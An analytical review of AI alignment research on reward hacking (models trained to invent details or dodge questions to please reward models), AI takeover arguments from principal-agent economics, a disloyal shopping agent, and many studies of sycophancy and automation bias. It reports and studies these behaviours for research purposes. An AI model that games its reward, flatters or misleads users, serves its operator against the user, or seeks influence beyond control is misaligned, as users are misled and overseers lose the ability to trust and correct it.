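Wang and Huang argue, without running experiments, that AI has an advantage over human employment because designers can inspect a reward model and calculate its distortion index before releasing a system. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that turns the index into a score for how well a set of tests covers each dimension. Building the software doesn't show that the index predicts anything, and one of Nadaf's findings is a reason for caution. In two widely used reward models, each internal component's apparent contribution to the reward did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf altered that component. The finding is about parts of a network, not qualities such as accuracy, but it shows that having a reward model's equations doesn't make it easy to see what the model rewards.

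Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They compared the language model to a firm and the reward model to its regulator. They trained small language models with reward models they had built, and used two larger reward models to judge true quality. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

None of the reward models could check facts, but they rewarded different things. One, built on the model Qwen, gave higher scores to confident details, while another, built on the model Llama, gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers then asked the trained models 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, and 300 real factual questions.

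| Language model | Training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Gave no answer to a factual question | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based reward | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama-based reward | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen-based reward | 100% | 10% | 30% |
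| Llama | Llama-based reward | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Correct answers became rarer in every case, as expected if training rewards something other than accuracy. The two rewards also distorted the same language model in opposite directions, so the distortion depended on which answers each reward model scored highly, which fits the economic account well.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that designers can predict distortions in advance. Nobody calculated a distortion index before training. On the Qwen model's original answers, the Llama-based reward model showed no preference between invented details and honest uncertainty. Its preference for avoiding the question appeared only in answers that the Qwen model wrote after training, so a designer who measured the rewards beforehand could have missed it.

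The same study tested a remedy from the economics of crime. In Gary Becker's theory, deterrence depends on the expected fine, so a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should work as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of answers during training, replaced the reward for those answers with the true quality score, and subtracted a fine if the original reward had been much too high. They then had other language models compare the trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning. These models preferred the trained model's answers 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with rare audits and large fines, and 71.4% with frequent audits and small fines.

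Becker's prediction failed, and the results favored the rival view that certainty deters better than severity. But the researchers attribute part of the difference to training, where a rare, enormous fine lets a few unlucky answers dominate an update to the model. People respond to fines by thinking about their chances of being caught, so even where the economists' advice worked, it may have worked for a different reason than it does with people.

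### An economist's case against AI catastrophe

If AI alignment is a principal-agent problem, the reassuring findings about human agents should apply to AI, not just the worrying ones. The economist Robin Hanson used this argument in 2019 against the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a gradual catastrophe in two parts. First, machine learning would make easily measured goals, such as profits or few complaints to the police, much easier to pursue than what people really want. Second, training might produce systems that seek influence, and people could eventually lose control of them in a sudden breakdown.

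Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this didn't fit a large economic literature on agents. Agents can earn "agency rents", which are gains beyond what it would take to hire them, because principals can't see everything agents know and do. Hanson expected these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so that people would lose more to more capable agents but also gain more from them. The literature had identified many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and noisy results, but not greater intelligence. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers.

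In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied with historical examples of child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish betrayal. A commenter objected that these examples were selected for their bad endings. Showing that a gap in ability is dangerous would require knowing whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones.

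Carlier and Davidson examined the dispute at length in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether the scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not, because ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich. People might be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future and could be much worse off if a conflict followed. Agency models measure what an agent gains while doing the job, not what it does with the gains afterwards. They would include an employee's shirking as an agency loss, but not the harm done if the employee used saved wages to buy a gun and shoot the employer.

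Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal in an unexpected way. Here the harm does occur while the agent is doing its assigned task, but most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it would be easy to write a model without this assumption. In such a model, a principal might pay an agent to reduce carbon dioxide without realizing that one way of doing so would kill everyone. Economists have seen little reason to study this disastrous result because it follows so directly from assuming that the principal is unaware of some actions.

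The literature has other gaps. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, and their conclusions often depend on fine details of the job. For example, Carlier and Davidson's essay originally said that agents would inevitably extract some rents. They changed this to say that agents could extract rents after a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model with imperfect monitoring in which agents extract none.

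Hanson disagreed in the comments. He wrote that real agency relationships must include many harmful actions that principals fail to foresee, and that economists would have had good reason to add such surprises to their models if models without them had explained those relationships badly. He also said that people can criticize any theory for having models that are limited and sensitive to their assumptions. His original point had been that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI will be radically different from the agents people already employ.

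This argument deserves more weight than it usually gets, because someone who makes AI risk sound familiar by calling it a principal-agent problem can't then dismiss the economists' results as irrelevant. People hire doctors, lawyers and fund managers who know far more than they do, and are seldom ruined by it. Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading of Christiano was reasonable, because Christiano's text did seem to say that people would become worse off in absolute terms.

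But Hanson's most important piece of evidence is weak. A model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't be used to compare cleverer agents with less clever ones, so it is no surprise that economists haven't found cleverer agents to be more dangerous. These models do show that an agent's perfect rationality need not ruin a principal who knows what the agent can do and can enforce the contract. People who fear AI catastrophe doubt that those two conditions will hold. The dispute therefore didn't settle whether Hanson's finding transfers to AI agents, because the finding wasn't shown to fail for them but its assumptions might.

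### What agency law covers

Lawyers have their own account of principals and agents, which includes problems that the economic models of AI leave out. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) find that law and computer science agree about incomplete instructions. If someone asks an agent to send a document overnight without naming a courier, the law gives the agent implied authority to choose a reasonable one. AI researchers likewise want systems to fill the gaps in a badly specified objective sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention the vase in the way. A robot with the same contract would knock the vase over, but the worker walks around it, knowing that law and custom supply the missing term.

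Loyalty has no such counterpart in computer science. Suppose a user asks an AI shopping agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, even though the purchase was within the user's limit. Wang and Huang's model has only one principal, so it can't represent this conflict between the user and the company, and if that principal is the company, the shopping agent has done nothing wrong.

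The law also protects people outside the relationship, such as a seller who may need to know whom an agent represents before deciding whether to do business. Riedl and Desai argue that AI agents should disclose this too. Copying the legal rules would not be enough, however, because the law relies partly on penalties, and a software agent has no money to lose. A human agent who spends $150 when the limit was $100, for example, may have to pay the extra $50.

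## Whether sycophancy in language models is one phenomenon

Sycophancy can mean agreeing with, flattering or validating a user too much. Because these are three different behaviours, it is risky to equate sycophancy with a concept from another field. Psychologists, for example, use "conformity" for going along with other people's opinions. That seems to describe a chatbot that drops a correct answer because the user objects, but not one that calls a dull poem brilliant before the user has said anything about it. A remedy for conformity could therefore leave the flattery unchanged.

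### What researchers count as sycophancy

Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people by someone who wants something from them. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition and shifted its focus from praise to agreement. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. A paper can fall into more than one category.

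| What the model responds to | Explicit form | Papers | Implicit form | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone can check | Endorsing the user's mistake | 44 | Carrying on without correcting a false premise | 11 |
| An opinion or value | Adopting the user's opinion | 30 | Leaving out the other side | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | Praising the user or their work | 12 | Lowering standards for the user | 1 |
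| The user's emotions | Endorsing feelings whether or not they fit the situation | 11 | Avoiding feedback that might hurt | 5 |

Most of what researchers know about "sycophancy" therefore concerns agreement with the user's claims and opinions, and may not apply to models that flatter. The same ambiguity affects companies' claims. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, but the model was still substantially sycophantic on a benchmark of personal advice. Both reports can be right if they concern different rows of the table.

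Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of all the experts surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours are sycophantic. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer after the user objects averaged 2.13 and unwarranted praise 1.74, while leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged only 0.39.

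The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, while that of the average across all experts was 0.960. Ye and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence that the concept is fragmented, but the high figure follows from the low one. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *n* ratings has a reliability of

*n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

which is 0.96 for 106 experts and an *r* of 0.184. Only the low figure is informative, and conceptual disagreement is not its only source. Some experts apply the label more readily than others to everything. Some may have misread the scale, since the ratings for "corrects errors in the user's input" varied so widely that a few experts must have marked it as sycophantic.

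On average, experts rated implicit ways of favouring the user's position about as sycophantic as explicit ones (1.20 and 1.13). When the behaviour concerned the user as a person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit forms only 0.14, which is close to neutral. But a survey of how experts use the word "sycophancy" can't settle what happens in models. People can disagree about whether the word covers a behaviour and still agree about everything else to do with that behaviour.

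### Benchmarks that move in opposite directions

If sycophancy is one trait, different benchmarks for it should roughly agree. SycEval tests how a model responds when its answer to a factual question is challenged. ELEPHANT tests the advice a model gives, for example whether it validates the user's feelings or accepts a doubtful premise. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

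One reversed ranking could be chance. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it followed three small open models through training. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, usually goes through instruction tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores, in per cent, before and after instruction tuning.

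| Benchmark | What it counts | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9 → 53.4 | 78.4 → 60.5 | 59.0 → 50.9 |
| Opinion questions | Siding with the user's stated beliefs | 71.4 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 84.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Validating the user, avoiding direct advice or accepting the user's framing | 41.2 → 76.6 | 52.9 → 83.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 |

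In all three models, the SycEval score fell while the other two rose. This could not happen if all three scores simply increased with the same underlying tendency.

However, the scores may depend on more than sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers mixes how strongly a claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that later training mostly affects firmness. Two equally deferential people will score differently if only one is sure of the answer. The fall in SycEval scores may therefore mean that the models became more confident rather than less deferential. In SmolLM3, an extra training stage before instruction tuning had already cut the SycEval score to 24.5%, and instruction tuning then raised it.

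Even one type of sycophancy in the taxonomy can vary widely by subject. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its responses about moral reasoning but only 1.3% of those about economics. Testing only economics questions would have revealed almost no excessive praise.

### Evidence from inside models

Some researchers look for the causes of these behaviours inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, searched the activations for traces of three behaviours:

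- Sycophantic agreement: the model endorses a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer.
- Genuine agreement: the model endorses a true claim.
- Sycophantic praise: the model compliments the user, for example with "You are brilliant."

Using arithmetic problems and simple facts, the researchers varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently. For each behaviour they then calculated

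direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it.

In the early layers of one model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, so the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently there, although it repeats the user's answer in both cases. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the other two in every layer.

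A direction can accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it. To test for a causal effect, the researchers added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model was answering, a technique called steering. The table shows how much this changed the rates of the three behaviours, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Direction used | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
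|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is a double dissociation between agreement and praise, since each changed while the other stayed nearly constant. It is stronger evidence than discriminant validity between two questionnaires, because the researchers changed the behaviours instead of only correlating them. Earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole because a direction calculated from a mixture of agreement and praise overlaps with both, and so changes both.

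The researchers had chosen questions that the models could answer, so Qwen3-30B almost never endorsed a false claim before steering. They therefore showed that steering can add sycophantic agreement to a model, but not that it can remove sycophantic agreement a model has learned. The effects were also less selective on harder questions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction for giving in to a user's objections, so the method doesn't work for every model and behaviour.

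Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether sycophantic agreement is itself one thing by comparing giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. For each kind, they trained a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize sycophantic responses from the model's activations, and tested it on the other kind. A probe scores 1 if it ranks every sycophantic response above every non-sycophantic one, and guessing would score 0.5.

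| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, probes for sycophancy about opinions and about facts each worked nearly as well on the other kind, and the steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.84. In Llama, the probes transferred badly and the cosine was −0.11, but steering only partly separated the two kinds. The direction from opinion examples changed the rate of giving in by 59 percentage points on opinions and 11 on facts, while the direction from factual examples changed it by 19 points on opinions and 22 on facts. Differences between the two sets of examples may explain some of the separation in Llama.

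If this finding holds up, whether sycophantic agreement is one phenomenon depends on the model. Two models can behave alike but be organized differently inside, so a remedy that works on both kinds of agreement in one model may work on only one kind in another.

Researchers can also divide sycophancy too finely. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) told a model to act out three motives for agreeing: warmth, a wish for approval, and fear of conflict. The responses were hard to tell apart from their text, but the three motives were perfectly separable in the model's activations. The separation remained when the researchers suggested the motives through situations instead of instructions. Neither result is surprising, because the model's inputs differed for each motive both times. A model's activations probably also distinguish flattery in French from flattery in German,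 which few people would call two phenomena. The three motives shared a dominant direction and most of the components they relied on, which fits variations on one behaviour at least as well as three separate behaviours.

### When agreeing is reasonable

It is easy to tell genuine agreement from sycophantic agreement when the answer is known. When the answer is uncertain, the user's opinion can be evidence, and a sensible adviser should give it some weight. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as the change in a model's belief that remains after accounting for this evidence.

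They ask a model for the probability of some outcome, such as whether a negotiation will succeed, under three conditions. The prompt mentions nobody's opinion, or says that a named third person expects the outcome, or says that the user expects it. The third person serves as a control, because their opinion is evidence too. The measure uses log odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

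sycophantic shift = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third person's opinion.

Suppose that a model answers 60% when the prompt mentions no opinion, 70% when Emma expects success and 85% when the user does. The log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.73. The user's opinion raises the log odds by about 1.33, but Emma's raises them by 0.44, so only the remaining 0.89 counts as sycophancy.

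Separating the shift specific to the user from the total shift can change how models compare. In one set of results, the total shift was 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and 0.55 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, so an ordinary before-and-after test would make them look fairly similar. The shift specific to the user was 0.62 for Llama but 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, which means most of GPT-4o mini's apparent sycophancy was a response to anyone's opinion.

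BASIL also separates sycophancy from error. Suppose a model assigns an outcome a probability of 0.5, then receives evidence to which it assigns twice the probability if the outcome will occur as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the model should raise its probability for the outcome to 0.67. If it raises it only to 0.55, and then to 0.65 once the user expresses an opinion, the opinion has moved the model closer to the right answer for the wrong reason. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy generally reduced the error of models that had reacted too little to evidence and increased the error of models that had reacted too much.

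The control isn't perfect. Users often know more than a stranger about their own negotiation, so some of the extra weight may be reasonable. On the other hand, a user who mentions only Emma's opinion may seem to share it, in which case the control hides some sycophancy. The method also measures only changes of opinion, so it can't detect a model that keeps its estimate and adds a compliment.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, go further and argue that agreeing with a user's false claims is a failure of the general ability to use new information. They gave models suggested answers to factual questions and attributed them either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were helpful corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted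 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore looked less sycophantic, but it was also less responsive to the trustworthy source. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they reduced how often models adopted suggestions from either one.

This seems to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that researchers can change sycophantic agreement without affecting genuine agreement. But in their experiment the model could already answer the questions correctly, so agreeing with a true claim didn't require new information from the user. A remedy could preserve that kind of agreement and still stop the model from using helpful corrections.

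Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief had about as much influence as before. This counts against the idea that the models adjusted their answers to please an audience, although a habit learned by pleasing people could persist without an audience. If the argument is right, endorsing a user's false claim is more like believing a misprinted textbook than praising a bad poem, even though endorsing the claim and praising the poem are both called "sycophancy" and believing the textbook is not.

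### A common cause in training

Sycophantic agreement and praise could still have a common cause, even though they doubly dissociate. Their separate directions show that someone can change agreement without changing praise in a finished model, but they don't show that the two behaviours arose separately.

The common cause usually proposed is training on human preferences, which can reward both agreement and praise. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' results count against this. On every benchmark, the three models showed at least 92% as much sycophancy after instruction tuning alone as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because models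 that had gone through preference training generated many of the instruction-tuning examples.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for OLMo 3, one of the same models. Preference training raised the model's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12% to 32%, whereas Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3.3 points at that stage. Both teams counted correct answers that the model gave up when challenged, but they used different questions and challenges, so benchmarks can give different results even within one cell of the taxonomy.

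Blank and colleagues also traced OLMo 3's sycophancy to half of its preference data, in which a large model had written all the preferred answers and a small model all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times more sycophantic, and OLMo 3 learned sycophancy from this difference even though the data contained no explicit examples of sycophantic agreement. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 0.6%.

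Blank and colleagues studied only agreement, but their experiment could be extended to test for a common cause. If swapping the answers also reduced flattery, the two behaviours would share a source in training. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. In Yang and colleagues' results, siding with the user's opinions and validating the user increased together between the base model and the end of instruction tuning, while giving in to the user on facts did not. These results hint at a common cause for some kinds of sycophancy, but not all.

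### The case for one term

The best evidence for a single construct comes from people's impressions of chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three studies read conversations and rate the chatbot. The ratings formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, and the researchers concluded that the groups are related parts of an underlying construct.

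But the researchers developed the final scale with chatbots that had been told either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, so agreement and flattery went together partly because the instructions combined them. Each person also gave all their ratings about one chatbot, and correlations can be higher when the same person rates everything, as with grit and conscientiousness. The scale also doesn't fully match expert opinion. Excitement is one of its three parts, but the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey gave "expresses excitement in engaging with the user" an average of −0.16.

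A broad term can be useful even when there is no single mechanism behind it. "Infection" covers diseases with different causes and treatments, and doctors keep the word because it helps them decide what to look for next. Cases of "sycophancy" likewise share a fault, since in each the model gives a user's views or feelings more weight than they deserve, and the term lets people report this problem before anyone has diagnosed it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable". It could do this without knowing whether flattery and agreement had the same cause. To repair the model instead, OpenAI would have needed to know which of the two a given change to its training would affect.

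## Sycophancy and automation bias

A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user does little harm unless the user takes its agreement seriously. Researchers who study how people use machines have warned for decades about automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary information. In *AI Sycophancy* (2026), the engineer Phillip Moore argues that sycophancy and automation bias are "the same phenomenon described from opposite ends". AI researchers focus on the system, which agrees too readily, while people in aviation, medicine and other regulated industries focus on the user, who trusts it too much. Moore also mentions network data suggesting that AI research communities seldom cite each other, which would help to explain the two names.

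The strongest version of the claim is that sycophancy and automation bias are the same event described from different sides, just as every sale is also a purchase. If so, neither can happen without the other, and anything that reduces one must also reduce the other.

The rival view is that sycophancy is a model's behaviour, automation bias is a human tendency, and either can cause overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists automation bias among several mechanisms researchers use to explain overreliance. It gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to reject it. This might happen because the programmer trusts machines too much, or because the model praised the programmer's own insecure design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence about advanced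 AI, also distinguishes the two, treating automation bias as a threat to people's competence in making decisions and sycophancy as a flaw in the information AI systems give them.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads people to miss problems that a system didn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias together with those on "complacency", in which people who are juggling several tasks stop watching the automated one closely. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but the paper proposes a single model to explain both. The two terms may therefore be a jangle (different names for the same thing) within the older field, even before any comparison with AI alignment.

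*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error. 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed medicines for nine invented cases, using simulated software that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts in simple cases reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3 percentage points, while incorrect software increased them by 33.3 points. The students also accepted false alarms in 65.8% of simple cases.

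Experts make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

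| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, and a radiologist who had just seen ten correct suggestions had some reason to trust the eleventh. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

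The experimenters had chosen the suggestions in advance, so the problem could not have been that the system was telling radiologists what they wanted to hear.

### One without the other

If sycophancy and automation bias are like selling and buying, neither should occur alone. These invented cases cover the four possible combinations.

| | The person relies on the output too much | The person does not |
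|---|---|---|
| **The output bends towards the user** | A shop owner says that a new branch will pay for itself. A chatbot wrongly agrees, and the owner ignores an accountant's warning. | The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, but the owner discounts the praise and listens to the accountant. |
| **The output does not** | An autopilot stops holding its altitude without sounding an alarm, and the crew doesn't notice the altimeter falling. | A navigation app suggests a closed road, and the driver sees the sign and turns back. |

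The autopilot and the discounted praise are the important cases because each involves only one of the two phenomena, and both have real counterparts. The mammogram experiment found automation bias where there could be no sycophancy. Moore, who works with AI every day, considers its constant agreement its worst fault and advises engineers to trust nothing they haven't verified. If Moore follows that advice, the model is sycophantic but Moore does not have automation bias. Many sycophancy benchmarks involve no person, because a program plays the user.

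This is a double dissociation, so the two terms do not cover the same instances. Moore could still defend a narrower claim about the shop owner who ignores the accountant. The essay describes the shared danger as "agreeable-but-wrong output that goes unchallenged", which fits that case exactly. But that output going unchallenged is a harmful result that the model and the person both contribute to, and each field's term also covers many other cases.

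Sycophancy is also the user's influence on the output, whereas automation bias is the output's influence on the user, so measuring them requires different experiments. Suppose a chatbot endorses a wrong sales forecast 70% of the time when the user believes the forecast and 20% of the time when the user doubts it. The 50-percentage-point difference measures sycophancy, and it would be the same if nobody read the answers. Now suppose managers accept the wrong forecast 30% of the time without advice and 55% of the time when software endorses it. The 25-percentage-point difference is the effect of the advice, and it would be the same regardless of why the software endorsed the forecast.

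Neither difference is necessarily a fault, because a reliable program's advice can be evidence for a person, just as a user's opinion can be for a model. Both terms refer to giving that advice or opinion more weight than it deserves.

This similarity suggests a different comparison from Moore's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in the diagnosis of tissue samples, describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often wrong AI output overturns a person's correct first judgement. SycEval counts how often a user's objection makes a model abandon a correct answer. The two measures have the same form, but the person and the model have swapped roles. The human counterpart of a sycophantic model is then someone who gives in to other people's objections, not the user who trusts the model. Likewise, the AI counterpart of a trusting user would be a model that relies too much on its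 tools.

### What agreeable chatbots do to their users

Sycophancy may do damage even without automation bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a perfectly rational person by choosing which true examples to show.

Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and considers two rules equally likely: "even numbers that go up by 2" and "any even numbers". Ten sequences fit the narrow rule, and 100 fit the broad one, including those ten. The user proposes the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. The user's probability for the narrow rule should then rise from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such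 example. But if the chatbot picks examples to fit whatever the user proposed, 8-10-12 is equally likely under both rules, and the probability should stay at 50%. A user who doesn't know how the chatbot picks will become almost certain of the narrow rule, even though the examples are no evidence for it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence of three numbers, stated their guess at the rule behind it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, following instructions that varied by group.

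| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's proposed rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's proposed rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's ideas. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. The difference between contradicting and confirming sequences could have been due to chance, so the experiment supports random examples more strongly than deliberate contradiction. More people dropped out of the random group than the other groups before the final confidence rating, which may have affected the averages.

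In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to choose. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

These results don't look like automation bias. According to Batista and Griffiths, the chatbot's sequences did fit the true rule, so participants weren't accepting false statements. They also didn't have to discount contrary information, since a chatbot that confirms their ideas shows them hardly any. Batista and Griffiths instead connect sycophancy with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. People often test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, and the chatbot supplies those cases. But Batista and Griffiths' mathematical argument holds even for users without this bias.

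Someone who agrees with Moore could reply that treating the chatbot's examples as a fair sample is itself misplaced trust in a machine. This experiment can't rule that out, because all the participants knew they were dealing with an AI system. A better test would give people the same agreeable advice and tell some of them that it came from a human.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included such a test. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine being in a quarrel in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, and were told that it came from either a person or an AI system. The wording was the same under either label. Participants trusted the supposed human more and thought the reply was better. But replies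 that took their side made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, and the label did not significantly change either effect.

This is good evidence that flattering advice can mislead people who have no special faith in machines, though the study doesn't rule out some effect of the label. The adviser doesn't have to be a machine, but trust in the adviser matters, since participants who saw it as more objective were swayed more.

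### Agreement as a cause of trust

Sycophancy could still cause automation bias by making people trust a system more. Moore's essay praises a 2025 paper on military AI, "Digital Yes-Men", for warning that sycophantic systems do harm by "inducing organizational overtrust". This causal claim implies that sycophancy and overtrust are different things.

Cheng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this link. In their live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with the other participants, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's competence 8% higher, its moral character 9% higher, and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

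The comparison may exaggerate the effect of agreement. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference in trust may come from people disliking criticism. The "dependence" in the title refers to what people said they would do, since the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back.

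We still need to know whether this extra trust makes people worse at catching a system's mistakes. Researchers could test this by having people talk to either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot about a quarrel, then giving everyone the same set of answers on an unrelated subject, some of them wrong. If the people who talked to the agreeable chatbot accepted more of the wrong answers, sycophancy would be a cause of automation bias.

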